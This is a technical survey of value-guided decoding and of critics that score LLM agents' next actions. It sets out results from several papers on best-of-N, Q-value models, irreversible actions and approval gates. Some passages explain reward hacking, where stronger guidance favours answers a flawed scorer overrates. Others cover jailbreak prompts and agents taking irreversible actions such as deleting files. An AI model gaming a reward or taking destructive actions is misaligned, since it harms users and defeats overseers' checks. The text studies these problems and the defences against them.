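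These versions stopped at the first complete answer to save time, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. They also usually used more computation than plain guidance. The results support erasing as a way to limit the effect of errors, but they don't show that it improves long mathematical reasoning.

The paper shows that beam search can fail even when every score is exact. Suppose the base model writes 20 random zeros and ones. Answers that begin with 1 always earn a reward of 1/512. Answers that begin with 0 earn 1 if their last ten digits are all 0, and otherwise earn nothing. A first digit of 0 therefore has a value of 1/1,024, half the value of a first digit of 1, so a beam of up to 512 prefixes eventually drops every answer that begins with 0. Sampling answers in proportion to base probability times reward would earn the full reward a third of the time.

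### When guidance leaves the training data

A value model usually learns from text that the base model wrote without guidance. Successful guidance produces more text that the base model rarely writes, so the decoder relies on the value model most where the value model had the least training data. If guidance leads to three choices that each had a 10% probability under the base model, about one training text in a thousand would contain the same sequence.

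Good average accuracy on the base model's text can hide this problem. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* illustrates this with strings of random zeros and ones. In a 20-digit version, the good answers all begin with ten zeros, which happens once in 1,024 base-model texts. A value model could give no useful information after those ten zeros and still have an excellent average score. The paper proves that no decoding method can make up for this if it relies only on such scores.

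Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, propose training on guided text as well. Their method, Iterative Value Refinement, works as follows:

1. The base model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. A reward model scores each answer, and the value model trains on these scores as copied outcomes.
3. The base model, now guided by the value model, writes new answers for the next round of training.

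The later rounds also suit the decoder better, because their labels estimate the reward if guidance continues.

An earlier version of the work, *Iterative Value Function Optimization for Guided Decoding* (2025), reports tests with four answers per prompt. The table gives average rewards for beam search over blocks, where a 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote summaries and an 8-billion-parameter one wrote dialogue. VAS trains its value model by temporal-difference learning on the base model's text.

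| Source of guidance | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 3.55 | 2.1 |
| FUDGE | 4.05 | about 2.7 |
| VAS | 4.15 | about 2.7 |
| New method, one round | 4.25 | 2.8 |
| New method, two rounds | 4.3 | 3.1 |

The unguided summaries averaged 3.2. Training on guided text (the difference between the last two rows) added 0.3 on dialogue but only 0.05 on summaries. A third round on dialogue raised the reward to 3.15. Two rounds therefore seem enough, and one may be enough for simpler tasks.

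The clearest evidence that guidance can make answers worse comes from Liu, Li and colleagues, who strengthened token-level guidance on summaries. The rewards of ARGS, FUDGE and VAS began to fall once the KL divergence from the base model passed 0.4. At 0.8 they were below 3.2, no better than the unguided summaries, while their new method reached about 3.5. One plausible cause is that guidance produced text unfamiliar to the value model, but stronger guidance also magnifies every other error in the scores. A developer can distinguish these causes by comparing the value model's accuracy on guided and unguided text.

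With GPT-4 as the judge, the new method's dialogue beat the base model's in 77.5% of comparisons, compared with 72.5% for DPO and 68.5% for VAS. These judgments are useful because the other results use the same reward model for training and evaluation.

Using a value model to guide a different base model from the same family apparently did little harm, so the training text may not always have to match the text being guided. A value model trained on the answers of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised that model's average reward by 11.8, a smaller Llama model's by 11.5, and a larger one's by 12.8.

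The other result comes from prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. One value model learned from a normal Llama model's answers, and another from the answers of a version without safety training. Guidance from the second value model raised the unsafe model's rate of safe answers from 65.3% to 86.2%, while guidance from the first raised it to 81.0%. The second also did slightly better at guiding the normal model. The unsafe answers may have given the second value model more examples of what to avoid, so covering a wide range of good and bad text could matter as much as matching the training text to the text being guided.

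### When the reward itself is wrong

Better value estimates can't fix a reward that measures the wrong thing. If a reward model gives padded answers higher scores, exact Q-values will also be higher for continuations that add padding. Improving the value model may then make the answers worse, because guidance will steer decoding more reliably toward answers the reward model overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking.

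According to Joo and Klabjan, several studies from 2025 found that best-of-N first improves true quality and then lowers it as N grows, if the reward is wrong. A simple example produces the same pattern. Suppose that a base model's answers fall into three groups:

| Type of answer | Share of samples | Reward score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30% | 0.80 |
| Wrong, with a low score | 69% | 0.30 |
| Wrong, but convincing to the scorer | 1% | 0.95 |

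Best-of-N picks a correct answer if the samples include at least one correct answer and none from the last group. The chance of this is

0.99ᴺ − 0.69ᴺ.

Accuracy is 30% with one sample, 87% with eight and 37% with 100. With eight samples, the scorer mainly filters out ordinary mistakes. With 100, the pool usually contains at least one convincing mistake, which gets the highest score. The average reward keeps rising as the number of samples grows.

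Guided decoding has the same weakness. If the exponential rule worked perfectly on complete answers, 86% of them would be correct at λ = 10 but only 25% at λ = 30. More generally, let u be an answer's true quality and r its reward. Differentiating the guided model's average quality with respect to λ gives

change in average u per unit of λ = Cov(u, r),

where the covariance is over the guided model's current answers. Stronger guidance helps as long as the better answers among them tend to have higher rewards. Once that relationship reverses, more guidance lowers quality.

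To test this, a developer can have people or an independent checker rate a sample of guided answers at each guidance strength, then compare the ratings with the rewards. Checking the relationship only on the base model's answers isn't enough. In the example above, reward and correctness are strongly related among those answers because the convincing mistakes are so rare.

Choosing from more samples doesn't always make answers worse at practical sample counts. In Joo and Klabjan's tests, best-of-N did slightly better with 64 samples than with 16 on both GSM8K and MATH-500. But the classifier in Li and Li's comparison chose worse solutions from 128 samples than from eight. The safe number of samples depends on the scorer and the base model.

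One proposed remedy adds a bonus for answers that resemble the other samples, since an answer that exploits the reward may look unusual. When Joo and Klabjan tested this method with Qwen and 64 samples, it raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 76.8% to 77.4% but lowered it on the 2025 AIME from 17.8% to 12.2%. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so the test shows no reliable effect in either direction. The bonus could also favour a mistake that many samples share.

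Where an automatic check exists, using it works better than a more elaborate selection rule. Running a program's tests or verifying a proof can catch a convincing mistake that the reward model misses, if the check covers what matters. When answers are judged by preference instead, the developer can stop increasing the guidance strength or the number of samples once independent ratings stop improving.

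### From symptom to cause

A useful first test is whether guidance raises the reward of the *finished* answers. If it doesn't, the problem is probably in the value model or the search. If it does but independent ratings don't improve, the problem is more likely in the reward.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Scores identify good finished answers but not good early prefixes | Weak early scores, or an outcome that is still open | Sample completions from early prefixes and compare success rates with scores |
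| The search keeps returning to short prefixes and rarely finishes | Scores that fall with length | Plot the average score against length for solutions that succeed |
| Chosen steps succeed much less often than their scores predict | Selection of lucky errors | Compare predicted and actual success for chosen steps and for random ones |
| All the prefixes in a beam fail in the same way | Shared errors on similar texts | Measure the similarity of the prefixes and try keeping more varied ones |
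| Beam search on probabilities does far worse than greedy decoding | Overrated texts or answers that stop early | Compare answer lengths, then read the answers with the highest probability |
| Guidance helps short answers but distorts or harms long ones | Small errors that add up | Use longer blocks or fewer choices, with the same total computation |
| The reward of finished answers falls as guidance gets stronger | Unfamiliar text or magnified errors | Test the value model separately on guided and unguided text |
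| The reward rises but independent ratings stay flat or fall | A wrong reward | Read the highest-scoring answers and compare reward with ratings at each strength |

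## Scoring an agent's next action

An agent is a language model connected to an outside environment, such as a computer terminal or a website. In each turn, the model writes an action, which may be a command, a tool call or a code edit. A program then carries out the action, and the environment's output is added to the prefix. Mistakes can do more harm here than in a maths solution, where a decoder that rejects a step wastes only the computation spent on it. A whole turn is the natural unit to score, because half a command has no effect.

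The environment's replies also change what a Q-value averages over. In a maths solution, the only uncertainty is what the base model will write next, but an agent may run a test that could pass or fail, and the scorer has to judge that action before the result is known. With a reward only at the end and no discount, Q(s, a) is the average of V(s followed by a and the reply) over the possible replies.

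### Choosing before acting

*Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev et al., 2025) studies environments that a program can't save, copy or rewind. Software engineering agents often work in a Docker container, an isolated set of files and programs. Restoring a saved container can break its running processes, and repeating the commands in a fresh container is slow and may lead to a different state. These problems rule out tree search, which must try several actions from the same state.

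Choosing the best of K next steps still works when each step is a whole turn. The agent samples K possible actions, a Q-value model scores them all before any runs, and the agent executes only the highest-scoring one.

Zainullina and colleagues tested this with four candidate actions per turn on 50 real software issues from SWE-bench Verified. A critic with 70 billion parameters raised the success rate of a fine-tuned Qwen agent from 22.8% to 32.4%. It also raised GPT-4o's from 22.0% to 29.2%, although the critic's training data contained no GPT-4o runs. Using the critic to pick the best of ten complete guided runs raised the Qwen agent's success rate to 44.1%, but this requires ten separate environments, and an agent working on someone's own computer has only one.

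### Why the highest Q-value is a good choice

The procedure rests on a standard theorem, which Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*. Let π be the policy for which the Q-values were computed, and let π̂ always take the action with the highest exact Q-value. Then

V^π̂(s) ≥ V^π(s) for every state s.

The argument has three steps:

1. The value of a state under π is a weighted average of its Q-values, so the highest Q-value is at least as large.
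2. Taking the best action now and letting π do the rest is therefore at least as good as following π throughout.
3. The same replacement can't lower the expected reward at the next turn either. Making it at every turn turns π into π̂.

An agent can't score every possible command, but the guarantee still holds when it samples only a few, as long as the scores are exact. The best of K samples is on average at least as good as a single sample, and a small K only limits the gain. In the running example, the best of four samples has an average Q-value of 0.60, compared with 0.36 for one.

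Learned scores do break the guarantee. Bhandari and colleagues describe their effect with two quantities. The sampling gain, g(s), is the average Q-value of the best candidate minus V(s). The selection error, ε(s), is the average amount by which the chosen action falls short of the best candidate. The change in expected reward is

1/(1 − γ) × average of [g(s) − ε(s)],

where γ is the discount factor and the average covers the states that the *guided* agent visits, with later states counting for less. Guidance helps if the average error is smaller than the average gain. With four candidates in the running example, g is 0.24. A random selector has an error of 0.24 and changes nothing. One that always prefers A to B and B to C lowers the expected Q-value to about 0.21, which is worse than having no selector.

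More candidates also make the selector more likely to pick an action whose score is too high by chance. Zainullina and colleagues found that success stopped improving at eight candidates, and that guidance raised the critic's average scores on failed runs.

The theorem also compares the guided agent only with π. It doesn't apply when a critic trained on one agent's runs guides a different agent, so GPT-4o's improvement is an experimental result that the theorem doesn't explain. Even with the original agent, guidance can lead to states unlike those in the training runs.

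### Learning from trees of runs

Two projects trained Q-value models on trees of runs, in which several attempts at a task share their early turns and then branch. Building a tree requires returning to earlier states, but the trained model can guide an agent that does not return to them.

Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *QLASS*, first fine-tuned a Llama-2 agent with 7 billion parameters on expert runs. The agent then explored each training task, branching only in the early turns and abandoning branches that ended with no reward. Each action's label came from the best continuation in the tree:

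Q(s, a) = immediate reward + 0.9 × highest Q-value among the next actions tried.

Suppose an action has three possible next actions in the tree, which end the task with rewards of 0, 0 and 1. The average reward is 0.33, but the first action's label is 0.9. These labels therefore aren't the fine-tuned agent's own Q-values, and the theorem doesn't cover them.

Lin and colleagues rescaled the labels in each tree to run from 0 to 1, then trained a network to predict them by minimising squared error. The scores can rank actions within a task, but they aren't probabilities of success. On a new task, the agent sampled two actions per turn and executed the higher-scoring one.

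The table gives average rewards out of 100 for online shopping (WebShop), science experiments (SciWorld) and household tasks (ALFWorld), all simulated in text. The last two columns show results on unfamiliar tasks.

| Method | WebShop | SciWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned agent | 63.1 | 53.0 | 67.2 |
| Best of six complete runs | 67.9 | 57.6 | 69.4 |
| QLASS | 70.3 | 66.4 | 82.8 |

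QLASS's gain on ALFWorld is too large to be noise, but its 2.4-point lead over best-of-six on 200 WebShop tasks could be noise. The best-of-six baseline is strong because it used the true final reward to choose among runs. However, in its pseudocode, QLASS also generates several guided runs and keeps the one with the highest true reward. Part of its advantage may come from information that a working agent wouldn't have.

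The discount factor of 0.9 makes a success ten turns later worth 0.35 times as much as an immediate one, which can discourage wasted actions. In one example, the unguided agent cooled a lettuce and put it on the counter, then kept opening and closing the fridge until it ran out of turns. But discounting can also discourage useful checks. Zainullina and colleagues found that their agent solved more issues as the discount factor approached 1, because lower values led it to skip steps such as testing.

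#### Learning which action was better

In *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Monte Carlo tree search to explore each training task. The search values each action by the average reward that followed it, not the highest. Zhai and colleagues considered these averages too noisy to use as exact targets, so they turned them into preference pairs. At each turn of the best run, they paired the action taken with the lowest-valued alternative from the same state. They then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on these pairs with DPO and used its log-ratio for an action as the Q-value.

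The agents chose among five actions per turn. One Q-value model per task guided all four agents, although its training data came only from Phi-3-mini. HotpotQA requires agents to search for and combine facts.

| Agent | WebShop alone | WebShop guided | HotpotQA alone | HotpotQA guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
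| GPT-4-turbo | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

Choosing the best of five complete Phi-3-mini runs by their true reward gave 0.50 on WebShop and 0.34 on HotpotQA. Without access to true rewards, the guided agent did clearly better than this on WebShop and about the same on HotpotQA. Each test had only 100 tasks, so the smaller gains are uncertain.

The Q-value model ranked 83% of new action pairs correctly on WebShop and 67% on HotpotQA. Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference partly to HotpotQA's right-or-wrong reward, which makes it harder to tell good actions from slightly better ones. Training on pairs of whole runs instead of single actions lowered the guided Phi-3-mini's WebShop score from 0.61 to 0.50.

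### Letting a language model choose

Bhandari and colleagues call the same procedure turn-level best-of-N, but replace the trained critic with an ordinary language model. This model reads the task, the history and all N candidates, then picks the one it judges most likely to make progress. Unlike the critic in Zainullina and colleagues' lookahead, it needs no training on the task and doesn't produce numerical scores. A trained critic may need much less computation to score an action. The study did not run one, so the comparison between the two methods is only conceptual.

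The experiments used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 long tasks in a computer terminal, with four attempts at each. The pass rates below are averages over two selectors, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The last column compares the tokens both models write with the tokens the agent writes alone.

| Agent | Candidates per turn | Pass rate | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon-375B | 1 | 73.3% | 1× |
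| K2-Horizon-375B | 4 | 77.9% | 3.6–3.9× |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 8 | 76.7% | 5.6–6.3× |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 1 | 47.5% | 1× |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 | 52.8% | 5.2–5.7× |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 8 | 55.2% | 8.2–8.7× |

The guided agents took 40–50% fewer turns, partly because the selectors favoured actions that edited or tested files over actions that only inspected them. Taking fewer turns kept K2-Horizon's token use below N times the original, but not Qwen's. The selector also has to read the history at every turn, and the table doesn't include those tokens.

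Increasing the number of candidates from four to eight helped Qwen only when Kimi-K3 was the selector, with successful attempts rising from 189 to 207 out of 356. With DeepSeek as the selector, successes went from 187 to 186.

Both selectors were stronger than the agents they guided. In public tests with a different agent program, Kimi-K3 alone passes about 88% of the same tasks. If a developer can afford to have Kimi-K3 read every turn, letting it do the task itself may be better than using it to guide a weaker agent.

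*Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) also tested a weak selector. On an easier terminal benchmark, an agent with 9 billion parameters passed 50.0% of attempts on its own. When it chose from a list of its own candidate actions, it passed 49.3% with four candidates and 51.0% with eight. When GPT-5.6 Sol chose from the list instead, the agent passed 64.6% with four and 68.0% with eight, so the candidates included better actions than the ones the small model picked. The small model did better when it compared two candidates at a time, passing 54.8% with eight, but comparing every pair takes 28 calls per turn.

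Strong selectors also make mistakes. One task asked the agent to merge three data files and label the values `source_a`, `source_b` and `source_c`. Kimi-K3 rejected five scripts with the right labels because they wrote the code without running it. It chose a script that ran immediately but used the labels `a`, `b` and `c`. The agent later checked the result against its own wrong labels, and Kimi-K3 approved the submission. Without a selector, the agent passed this task in all four attempts.

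### Which actions can be undone

A payment or a public message may be harder to reverse than a bad edit to a private file. *POLAR* (2026) points out that one irreversible mistake can ruin hours of correct work, and no later reasoning can repair it.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the full earlier state, the agent must already have the authority to restore it, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. Restoring a backup can still cause harm if it erases a colleague's later edits. Their draft register of 536 agent tools places 115 in the least reversible category. These labels are judgments, many made with AI assistance, so the share is only a rough guide.

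A Q-value doesn't account for irreversible harm unless the reward does. If the reward is 1 for completing the task, deleting someone's files to free disk space can have a Q-value near 1. The score must include a penalty for such harm, or a separate rule must block the action.

### The cost of a false alarm or a missed error

In a maths solution, a missed error usually costs one wrong answer, and a false alarm costs some extra tokens or a discarded sample. For an agent, a missed error can cause lasting damage, so it makes sense to accept more false alarms before an irreversible action. Suppose that asking a person costs one minute and would catch the mistake. If p is the chance of a mistake and L is the minutes lost to it, asking is worthwhile when

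p × L > 1.

The agent should ask when p is above 20% for an edit that would take five minutes to repair, and when p is above about 0.17% for a deletion that would take ten hours to repair. A learned score is unlikely to be accurate at such low probabilities, so a fixed rule for dangerous actions is safer.

False alarms are expensive too if they interrupt an agent that was doing well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, used a critic to predict failure during a run. When it raised a flag, the system either undid the last action or warned the agent. If p is now the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those that intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it ruins, the change in the success rate is

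p × r − (1 − p) × d.

The critic had an AUROC of 0.94, yet on HotpotQA even the best result with intervention was a drop in one agent's success rate from 64.0% to 38.5%. Interventions helped slightly on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed. In a pilot there with Qwen-3-8B, the agent failed 89% of the time without intervention. Intervening rescued 12% of the runs that would have failed and ruined 56% of those that would have succeeded, for an expected gain of about 4.5 percentage points. With the same rescue and ruin rates, intervention would do harm at any failure rate below 82%.

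Agents may also damage sound work when they are wrongly told they made a mistake. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested a gate that blocked destructive actions until the agent cited evidence of a mistake or the user confirmed the request again. The gate cut over-correction by about 72%. Choosing among actions before execution should be less disruptive because the agent never sees a warning, so a false alarm usually only leads it to execute a somewhat worse action.

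Requiring approval also interrupts harmless runs. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs through a gate that requires approval for actions that are hard to undo or could leak data. It would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action, while a simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes would have stopped 18. But the gate would also have required approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs, or about 1.6 times per run. The simple rule would have required it almost as often, 1,895 times. The 11 attacks that the simple rule would have missed all involved web requests, which the gate treated as a possible way to leak data.
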